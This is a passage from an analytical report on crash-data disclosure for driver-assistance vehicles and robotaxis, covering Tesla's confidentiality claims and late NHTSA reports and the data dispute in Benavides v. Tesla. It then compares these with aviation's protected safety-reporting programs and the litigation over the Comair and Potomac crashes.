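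The matches revealed facts missing from police and press accounts. A Model 3 that left the road in Clute, Texas, and killed its driver had been traveling at 104 mph with driver assistance engaged. In Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, vehicles rear-ended Model 3s that had stopped in live highway lanes, killing both Tesla drivers. Florida troopers could not explain why the car there had stopped. A narrative might show whether the software or the driver stopped it, and whether the two crashes had the same cause.

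Matching federal crash records to news reports is a credible method, because two different fatal crashes are unlikely to share a time, city and vehicle model. Electrek also anticipated one of the matches. It pointed out that the federal data did not include a crash reported in the news, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed a man in an oncoming SUV. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the crash appeared in the next data release.

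Some matches are weaker than others. News outlets had described the other vehicle in a motorcyclist's death in Moraine, Ohio, only as a sedan, while Tesla's report lists a Model X, which is an SUV. Tesla marked driver assistance as "verified engaged" in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, a crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, it marked driver assistance only as reported to be engaged.

Even with a correct match, the order's 30-second window means that a report of an engaged system doesn't show that the system caused the crash or was still steering at impact. Because the version is withheld, the data also don't show directly whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y hit a pickup while turning left, and a passenger died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, presented FSD as confirmed, but Tesla's data confirm only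 that driver assistance was engaged. The left turn makes FSD likely, though even Electrek's own list claims only that the turn "points to" FSD.

The nine are not a representative sample either, because Electrek can only match deaths that the press covered in enough detail and that each fit only one report. It can show that particular crashes involved driver assistance, but not how often the assistance fails. It has filed public-records requests to find out whether the police received Tesla's raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of the data.

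### Reports that arrived months late

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002 to check whether Tesla was complying with the Standing General Order. The agency had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. NHTSA listed more than 120 reports, many of which had arrived in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis.

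Tesla blamed its late crash reports on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. Early information also suggested faulty communication from some of the cars. NHTSA sent a letter asking for details in September and replaced it in October with a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency asked for a history of outages, an account of how Tesla looks for reportable crashes, and confirmation that Tesla had finished searching "older data" that its systems had not processed properly.

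The most important question was when Tesla first had notice of each crash, because the deadline runs from then. If the data never reached Tesla, it may have had no notice and missed no deadline. If the data were on its servers but unprocessed, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice under the order's broad definition. Tesla could then be liable for penalties even if its explanation is true.

Tesla reported a fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened on November 28, 2023. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the system that detects when glare, fog or dust is impairing the car's cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The timing fits Tesla's claim that it learned of crashes late, but doesn't prove it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. Tesla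 has since settled a lawsuit over what appears to be the same death, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*.

Some crashes may be missing altogether. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and in March 2026 the agency said this could have led to under-reporting.

In the revised letter, NHTSA also asked how Tesla handles crashes it learns of through complaints or lawsuits when its own data don't support the allegation that driver assistance was engaged. It asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. Both questions concern whether such an allegation is enough to require a report, which the order does not settle.

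Tesla sent an initial response on November 21, 2025. In an accompanying *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep all the marked material confidential "in perpetuity", including Tesla's account of how it identifies and investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty, and in October 2026 Electrek still described the investigation as under way.

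### Waymo's suit against the California DMV

Companies that publish their crash narratives may still try to keep other safety information confidential. In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV in Sacramento to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's application for a driverless permit. Someone had requested the application under the state's public-records law and received a copy with Waymo's redactions. When the requester objected to the redactions, the DMV told Waymo that it would release the redacted parts unless a court intervened.

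Waymo wanted to withhold details of how its cars handle certain driving conditions, when its staff step in to help a car, and how it deals with collisions. It called these trade secrets and argued that releasing them would discourage companies from investing in self-driving technology in California. In February a court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the details secret.

Waymo had unusually good reason to worry about competitors, since Uber had given it shares worth about $245 million in 2018 to settle a lawsuit over stolen self-driving technology. But an explanation of how a company analyzes its collisions would also interest an injured person's lawyer, and a safety researcher might learn more from it than from a paragraph on a single crash.

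### Is the motive competition or litigation?

The confidentiality rules cover harm from competitors, so a company would gain nothing by telling NHTSA that it was worried about lawsuits. Tesla's failure to mention lawsuits is therefore only weak evidence about whether they motivated its requests. Tesla did admit to one motive besides competition in its November 2025 request, when it warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand.

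The argument that disclosure would help competitors is plausible for software versions. A rival that could count crashes by version might learn which changes had worked, although a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same count. The argument is much less convincing for crash narratives. A rival learns almost nothing from reading that a truck hit a Tesla at a stop sign, and Tesla's direct robotaxi competitors routinely publish such accounts.

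Tesla seems more likely to have withheld narratives under a blanket policy than to have picked out facts that would hurt it in court. It withheld harmless narratives too, and many of those 17 would have helped its defense. Tesla may have adopted such a policy for legal consistency or out of habit.

The best circumstantial evidence of a litigation motive is that Tesla released its robotaxi narratives but withheld its Level 2 narratives. If competition were the main concern, Tesla should be at least as eager to protect the robotaxi reports, which describe its newest product. The Level 2 narratives cover far more crashes, including deaths, and therefore far more possible lawsuits. But fear of bad press would produce the same choice, since 17 mostly minor robotaxi incidents are much easier to explain than thousands of Level 2 crashes. Electrek also claims that Tesla gives details when they help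 it, as it did after a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where it could say that the driver had overridden the system.

Withholding a crash narrative could prevent some lawsuits, because the relatives of someone who died in a Tesla may not know that driver assistance was on. It also leaves lawyers with fewer details to search when they look for similar crashes to show that Tesla knew of a danger. It would have less effect on a family that had already sued, because its lawyers could demand the report in discovery. Tesla benefits from withholding the narratives, but that isn't evidence that it withheld them for this reason.

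An internal message linking a confidentiality claim to a lawsuit would be better evidence, though the company might be able to keep it privileged. A pattern could also help, such as a company claiming confidentiality more often once someone had hired a lawyer. Tesla's Level 2 claims can't show such a pattern because the company withholds almost everything.

Litigation might affect which crashes are reported late or not at all. In its September letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash the company had learned of through consumer claims but had not reported, along with any related lawsuits and arbitrations. With that list, the agency could have checked whether crashes that led to legal claims were more likely to be missing. NHTSA dropped the request in its October letter without giving a reason.

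## What settlements keep secret and what trials bring out

An injured person who sues can usually force a company to hand over the facts in a crash narrative it withheld from the public. But what the lawyers learn rarely becomes public, because several routine legal arrangements keep it between the two sides.

### How a lawsuit's findings disappear

The robotaxi company will probably want a protective order before it gives the San Francisco cyclist's lawyers its chat threads and logs. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge grant one for good cause, for example to protect trade secrets. The two sides often agree on a single order for the whole case, and the company then stamps documents "confidential" as it hands them over. A judge looks at a document only if someone objects to the stamp. The cyclist's lawyers can already read the document, so objecting would take time and gain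 their client little.

In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in a case against it. Judges are more reluctant to seal documents that a party has filed with an important motion or shown to a jury, so the most stays secret in cases that end before either happens. Many protective orders require the lawyers to return or destroy the documents when the case ends, so the next person injured by the same fault has to start discovery again, perhaps without knowing what to ask for.

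A settlement is a private contract, and the parties normally tell the court only that the case is over. In a 2004 study, the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 of about 289,000 civil cases. The complaint remained public in 97 percent of the cases with sealed agreements. However, most settlement agreements never reach the court file, so the study could not count them. A public complaint also doesn't show whether discovery confirmed its allegations.

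A settlement can keep evidence from NHTSA, though it doesn't cancel a company's duty to report a crash to the agency. Motor-home owners sued for years over failures of Goodyear's G159 tire, while protective orders and confidential settlements prevented them from sending NHTSA what they had found. The agency opened an investigation in late 2017, after a court ordered Goodyear's records released to it. Goodyear recalled the tires in 2022.

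Arbitration moves a dispute from court to a private decision-maker who usually keeps no public docket. In arbitration, Tesla owner Marc Dobin won a refund of the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Dobin was free to talk about the award, but it doesn't bind other arbitrators. Arbitration clauses generally cover only people who agreed to them, such as buyers and passengers, so a cyclist hit by the car can still go to court.

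### The price of silence

*Hush Money* (1999), by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, analyzes why both sides may want to keep a settlement secret. If news of the first settlement would alert other victims, secrecy saves the company money, and the first plaintiff can demand a share of the savings. The agreement harms later victims, who have no part in it. Some never learn that they have a claim, and others negotiate without evidence that the first plaintiff's lawyers already had.

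A simplified version of the bargain shows which cases this removes from public view. Let *a* be the award the plaintiff expects at trial and *b* the award the company expects. Let *K* be the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* the value of secrecy to the company, and *T* the value the plaintiff places on a public hearing. They go to trial only if

*a* − *b* + *T* > *K* + *S*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plaintiff expects to win $12 million at trial, the company expects to lose $8 million, and a trial would cost the two sides $3 million in total. If neither cares about publicity, they go to trial, because the $4 million gap exceeds the cost. If secrecy is worth $5 million to the company, they settle. If the plaintiff would also give up $6 million to have the facts heard in public, they go to trial. Secrecy is worth more to the company when the evidence would do more damage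 in future cases, so companies will often pay the most to settle the cases from which others could learn the most.

In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum modeled how confidential settlements affect product safety. A firm that can keep early injuries quiet has less reason to invest in safety, and products in the model are less safe on average than when settlements are open. But secrecy can hurt the firm, because buyers who expect it will pay less.

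Arthur Miller, a scholar of civil procedure, defended secrecy in the Harvard Law Review in 1991. He argued that companies would fight over every document if discovery exposed them to the public, so cases would take longer and plaintiffs might see less evidence. Some injured people also want privacy or need the money soon.

### Laws against hiding a hazard

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, forbids courts to conceal a public hazard and makes contracts that do so unenforceable. The act covers products that have injured someone and are likely to do so again. Under a Texas court rule from the same year, court records are presumed open. For matters of public health or safety, the presumption also covers some settlements and some unfiled discovery documents. Congress has repeatedly considered a similar federal law but has not passed one.

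These laws work only if someone invokes them. Once the parties have settled, neither has much reason to, and a journalist can't easily challenge the secrecy of a document without knowing it exists. NHTSA tried a more modest approach in 2016, when it issued nonbinding advice that lawyers write an exception into protective orders and settlements so that people could send safety information to the agency.

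Evidence on the effect of such rules is thin. The federal trial court in South Carolina restricted sealed settlements in 2002, and critics predicted that parties would stop settling. Joseph Anderson, the judge who had promoted the rule, told a Senate committee in 2007 that they had not, but this is evidence about the court's workload, not about safety. The state laws have not ended sealing in federal court. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of 115 large federal product-liability cases over two decades.

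### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and ran through a T-intersection at 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the next year.

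Both sides needed the collision snapshot, a file of what the car's cameras and software recorded before the crash. Tesla can turn it into a video showing what the car detected and planned to do. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the car uploaded the snapshot automatically right after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

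The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla told them it had camera footage and some logs but had never received the snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip and found nothing, according to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any video it could. Two months later, Tesla repeated that it had nothing more.

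The car's computers had been with the Florida Highway Patrol all along. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took them to a Tesla service center for a meeting one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data on it were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

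In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers from the police. They hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but he opposed this and worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and the record that Tesla had received it.

Tesla then conceded that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favor without a trial. She refused in an April 2025 order, finding too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately. She blamed its "negligent failure" to find the data and made it pay the plaintiffs' costs. She noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months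 before trial.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "perfect storm". He told jurors that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot because it helped the defense by showing that McGee had time to react. This is a reasonable argument against a motive, but Tesla could hardly have relied on it while it believed the file did not exist. According to the Post, testimony from a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Tesla later pointed out that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that nothing relevant had been lost. Bloom's ruling does not clear Tesla, since the plaintiffs had to meet a very demanding standard of proof, but she had examined far more of the evidence than any outsider.

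She issued the order under seal. If the case had settled that spring, the public might never have learned that Tesla had the data.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo for Tesla's share of their losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

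Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It blamed McGee alone, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It relied heavily on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over similar Autopilot features. Tesla also warned that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features that careless drivers might misuse.

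In its motion, Tesla emphasizes the lost snapshot. After jurors had heard days of testimony about it, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but she still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. Tesla quoted the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, who told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Cummings couldn't know what the jurors were thinking, and they had other evidence to consider. If she was right, though, a company can have to pay heavy damages for appearing to conceal data even when the judge finds only carelessness.

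Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. A business coalition also filed a brief against the verdict, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending.

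### What the public learned

The crash happened two years before NHTSA's Standing General Order, so Tesla never had to report it under the order. Most of what outsiders know about the car's behavior comes from the lawsuit.

Much of the evidence appeared shortly before the trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where Judge Bloom reviewed it to decide which claims a jury should hear. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot gave only a visual alert when it shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

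Bloom's order also shows Tesla knew that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which the system issues to inattentive drivers, in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and then resumed driving with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his access. The order reports that Tesla never responded to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. It also describes a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

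The trial added the reconstructed video and sworn accounts of what happened to the data. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, less than two seconds of travel at 62 miles per hour, and a pedestrian at 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs maintained that other log data, which Tesla had also produced late, showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away. McGee admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds. A safety engineer could learn a good deal from those three distances, but a federal crash report would not include them.

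In discovery, Tesla also admitted knowing of eight other collisions, earlier or later, in which an inattentive driver had been using its automatic steering. Bloom let the jury hear about them as evidence of what Tesla knew, but not as proof of a defect.

Either side could have kept most of this secret by settling. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo told the Post that they had refused "a lot of money" from Tesla because the offer was confidential and they wanted people to know what had happened. Their *T* in the inequality above was unusually large.

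### Do lawsuits teach anyone about safety?

In *When All Else Fails* (2007), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that plaintiffs' lawyers, who have the power to demand evidence and a financial reason to use it, can bring out risks that regulators miss. She points out that regulators depend on manufacturers for data and may face political pressure to leave those companies alone.

*Benavides* fits this argument well, except that the lawyers' formal power to demand evidence was not enough. Tesla gave wrong answers to discovery requests for more than a year. The truth came out because the police had kept two computers for five years and the plaintiffs found a hacker who could read them. He told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover the data from a car that crashed today.

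In at least one other case, a wrongful-death suit, a court found that Tesla had failed to produce thousands of pages of records in discovery, Electrek reported. Tesla then delivered about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless", four days before a hearing on sanctions. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post hostile to Tesla, describes what appears to be the same case. It reports that the judge found that Tesla willfully disregarded two orders, a much harsher conclusion than Bloom's, and that the parties are still fighting over whether Tesla's internal incident tracker is privileged. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family in a Florida suit over a 19-year-old's death has asked for sanctions that would end the case, because Tesla allegedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

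A company might learn from a lawsuit even if the public doesn't. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studied this in police departments and hospitals. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) covers five departments that analyzed the claims against them. Schwartz found that lawsuits revealed misconduct the departments' other reporting systems had missed. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed hospital staff nationally and interviewed 35 people responsible for managing risk and patient safety. They described lawsuits as a useful source of information about errors, and hospitals were becoming more open despite the risk of being sued.

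Schwartz's hospital findings challenge the view that liability simply silences people, although they depend on what staff told her about their own institutions. They also apply only where somebody studies the claims. Schwartz found in earlier work that most police departments made little effort to study theirs, and GM long failed to learn from its ignition-switch lawsuits. A robotaxi company might learn less from lawsuits than a hospital does, since its cars already record nearly everything. But a plaintiff's expert could still notice something that the company's engineers had overlooked or preferred not to pursue.

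### Which incidents become well documented

Only about 1 percent of federal civil cases reach trial. As of August 2025, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases before trial, by the Post's count. The cases that are tried also differ from ordinary crashes. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A jury may sympathize more with a bystander than with someone who misused the system, and a bystander has not signed an arbitration clause.

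Parties are also most likely to go to trial when they disagree about who would win. A company that is plainly at fault has good reason to settle early, so the clearest software failures may leave less public evidence than crashes in which a reckless driver shares the blame. The woman dragged by the Cruise car settled her claim, and the public learned about that crash mainly from regulators' demands. Lawyers seldom take cases over minor injuries, because expert witnesses can cost more than the claim is worth. Nobody has damages to sue for after a near miss, even if engineers could learn a lot from it.

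Cases that reach a verdict take years to get there. More than six years passed between the crash near Key Largo and the jury's decision, and by then Tesla had recalled its cars over drivers' inattention. The trial produced an exceptionally detailed account of how a 2019 car behaved, but too late to warn anyone who bought one that year.

A large verdict can also make the next trial less likely, because the company then expects to lose more in court and will pay more to settle confidentially. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had been engaged about 12 minutes before the crash. The judge had cleared the way for a jury to hear the case,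 including Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, but the settlement ended the case before a jury could hear the evidence, and its terms are confidential.

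## How aviation protects people who report

People who want legal protection for incident reports usually cite aviation, where pilots have been telling the US government about their own mistakes for half a century. Several schemes encourage this, and most of them protect individual workers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. They do much less to protect an airline from lawsuits by people it injures.

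### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit it weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. The investigation exposed how little people in aviation shared about hazards, and according to AOPA, a pilots' association, it led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

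The FAA started the reporting program in 1975 but decided that people would say more to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or an error. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects their identities. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy, so it can't later give the name to anyone, even a court. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved before the account goes into a public database.

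The FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish a pilot. It may still learn of the same violation from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
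- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The stamped strip proves the filing date. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for this waiver, so the database probably overrepresents events in which someone feared they had broken a rule.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to report them through it, and it forwards any such reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

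### Reporting inside an airline

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the rules. The committee accepts timely, detailed reports of inadvertent errors but rejects any that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsehoods. Neither the airline nor the FAA can discipline an employee on the basis of an accepted report. If the FAA has other evidence of the violation, it can issue at most a warning notice or a letter of correction. Air traffic controllers, most of whom work for the FAA, have a similar program.

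Flight-data monitoring collects data from an airline's aircraft recorders, so it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. It can show, for example, that the airline's crews often approach one runway too fast. Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA will not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must send the FAA aggregate data, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. This rule is unusual because it protects the company as well as its staff. Another FAA program gives companies "positive incentives" to disclose and correct their own violations.

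Airlines and unions also wanted protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. A 1996 law, 49 USC 40123, and the FAA's regulations in 14 CFR Part 193 allow the agency to keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential. It can still release the information to correct an unsafe condition, help a criminal investigation or obey a court order. Part 193 covers voluntary reports, whereas Tesla claimed confidentiality for its narratives in crash reports that NHTSA requires.

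### A near miss in April 2024

The NTSB's report reproduces an ASRS account from an airline pilot who was landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in April 2024. The cockpit's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) alerted the crew to an aircraft about 300 feet below, which the pilot never saw but took to be a helicopter. Air traffic control had not warned them about it. The crew adjusted their descent as TCAS instructed and landed normally. The pilot suggested timing airline approaches so that planes would not cross above helicopters over the river.

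The pilot's report to NASA made this account public without naming anyone on board. The pilot could also have filed an ASAP report. The plane's recorders would normally have captured the TCAS instruction, so the airline could have found the event in its flight data even if the pilot had told nobody. If the pilot mentioned the instruction to a controller, the controller had to file a separate mandatory report.

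The pilot does not seem to have broken any rule. If the crew had also dropped below a required altitude by mistake, the FAA could have discovered this on radar and recorded a violation. But a pilot with a clean record who had written to NASA within ten days would have kept their license and paid no fine. A pilot who wrote on the eleventh day would have lost this waiver of penalties, although the FAA still could not have used the report itself.

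If the maneuver had thrown a flight attendant to the floor and broken her leg, federal rules would have counted it as an accident, and NASA would have forwarded the report with the pilot's name on it. A passenger with the same injury could have sued the airline, questioned the pilot under oath and demanded the recorder data. Nobody was actually hurt, so nobody had reason to sue, and the public would probably never have heard of the event without the pilot's report.

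### When people die

After a serious crash, the NTSB leads an investigation to find the cause and recommend changes. It is independent of the FAA and cannot fine anyone. It lets airlines and manufacturers help with the technical work, but doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent them.

Under 49 USC 1154(b), nobody may use any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. A jury therefore never sees the agency's conclusion about who or what caused the crash. The NTSB applies this ban to the report that contains its conclusions, but does not object if plaintiffs use its investigators' factual reports on matters such as the wreckage and the weather. The plaintiffs' own experts can then use those factual reports to argue for the same conclusion the NTSB reached.

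A neighboring provision restricts access to cockpit voice recordings, but a judge can order disclosure if a party needs the audio for a fair trial. The law firm Holland & Knight (2010) describes a case in which a judge did so under a protective order because the recording "is often the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case".

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for these investigations, makes preventing accidents their sole purpose and excludes blame and liability. It also requires countries to protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless the authorities decide that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) points out that investigators should publish a final report within twelve months if they can.

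### What the victims' lawyers got from Comair

On August 27, 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists 49 people killed and one seriously injured.

Because this was an accident, a report to NASA could not have protected anyone involved. The NTSB investigated, but families who sued Comair could not use the NTSB's report as evidence. To show that Comair had been lax about safety before the crash, they asked for its earlier ASAP reports. Comair replied that the law protected those reports.

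The best precedent for Comair was *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on Dec. 20, 1995* (1997). In that case, a federal court in Florida created a new privilege for ASAP reports because it worried that people would stop reporting if plaintiffs could read what they wrote. To get the reports, plaintiffs had to show a very specific need for them and that they could not get the information elsewhere.

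In January 2008, a magistrate judge in Kentucky declined to follow the Cali decision and ordered Comair to produce the reports. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union filed briefs supporting Comair, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). The regional airlines' trade association argued that the program depended on reports being voluntary. District Judge Karl Forester upheld the order in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006* (2008), and Comair handed over the reports the next month, as AIN (2008) reported. The court reasoned that Part 193 limits what the FAA may disclose but gives the airline no privilege of its own, as Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains. The plaintiffs received the reports under a confidentiality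 order, so the public did not see them.

One family took its case to a jury and won $7.1 million. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (Teich, 2023) identifies it as the only wrongful-death case from the Comair crash to go to trial. Aviation's reporting rules did not stop the family from proving its case or protect Comair from having to pay.

Another federal court agreed with the Kentucky judges in a case over the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air plane near Buffalo, which killed 50 people. Colgan relied on the Cali privilege, but in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), the judge ordered it to produce its ASAP reports from 2005 onward. He reasoned that Congress had considered the risk that disclosure would discourage reporting, and had protected cockpit recordings but not these reports. That is a strong argument about who should create a privilege, but settling whether disclosure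 discourages reporting requires evidence about how people behave.

The table compares the protections.

| Material | Whom or what the rule shields | Threat it removes or limits | What victims' lawyers can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA report | The person who files | FAA penalties | The public version, without names |
| ASAP report | The employee who files | FAA penalties and discipline by the airline | Usually the report, under a confidentiality order |
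| Flight data | The airline and its employees | FAA penalties | The data, if a judge orders disclosure |
| Cockpit recording | The crew's privacy | Publication | The audio, if a fair trial requires it |
| NTSB accident report | The investigation | Use as evidence in a damages suit | The published report to read, but other evidence to prove the facts |

A pilot who admits a mistake mainly fears losing a license or a job, and the FAA and the airline can promise not to take either away. If the mistake injures somebody, the airline or its insurer normally pays the damages. Robotaxi companies write their own crash reports and also pay the damages, so a promise like NASA's would not address their litigation incentive. In the earlier model, it would change neither *q*, the chance that a plaintiff obtains a document, nor *D*, the damages the document would add.

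After the Lexington ruling, a pilot could still file an ASAP report without risking their license, but the airline had a new reason to worry that keeping thousands of candid reports could hurt it in litigation. Airlines run these programs voluntarily and could close them.

### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines. The jet was about to land at Reagan National, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter had been following a published route along the Potomac that crossed beneath the approach to Runway 33. A helicopter over the riverbank at the route's 200-foot limit would have been about 75 feet below a landing jet. The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of this route among the causes, along with the agency's failure to review the available data and act on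 warnings.

Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport for years. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 85 ASAP reports about them. Controllers filed 26 reports through their own voluntary program between 2011 and 2023, and the ASRS database held 33 from 1988 onward. The reports described many of the problems that investigators later found, including helicopters above their altitude limits and one controller handling both helicopters and planes.

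These counts can't show how often close calls happened. People choose whether to report, several may report the same event, and a busy airport will produce more reports than a quiet one. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar showed commercial planes and helicopters near the airport coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Pilots filed fewer than two ASAP reports a month about close calls.

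Many of the radar encounters may have been routine, with one pilot watching the other aircraft and staying clear of it, so pilots didn't necessarily ignore more than 99 percent of near misses. Radar shows only 85 encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about two a month, which is close to the rate of ASAP reports. Nobody has shown that the pilots were reporting those same encounters. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and the NTSB has recommended that it create one and publish a database of such events.

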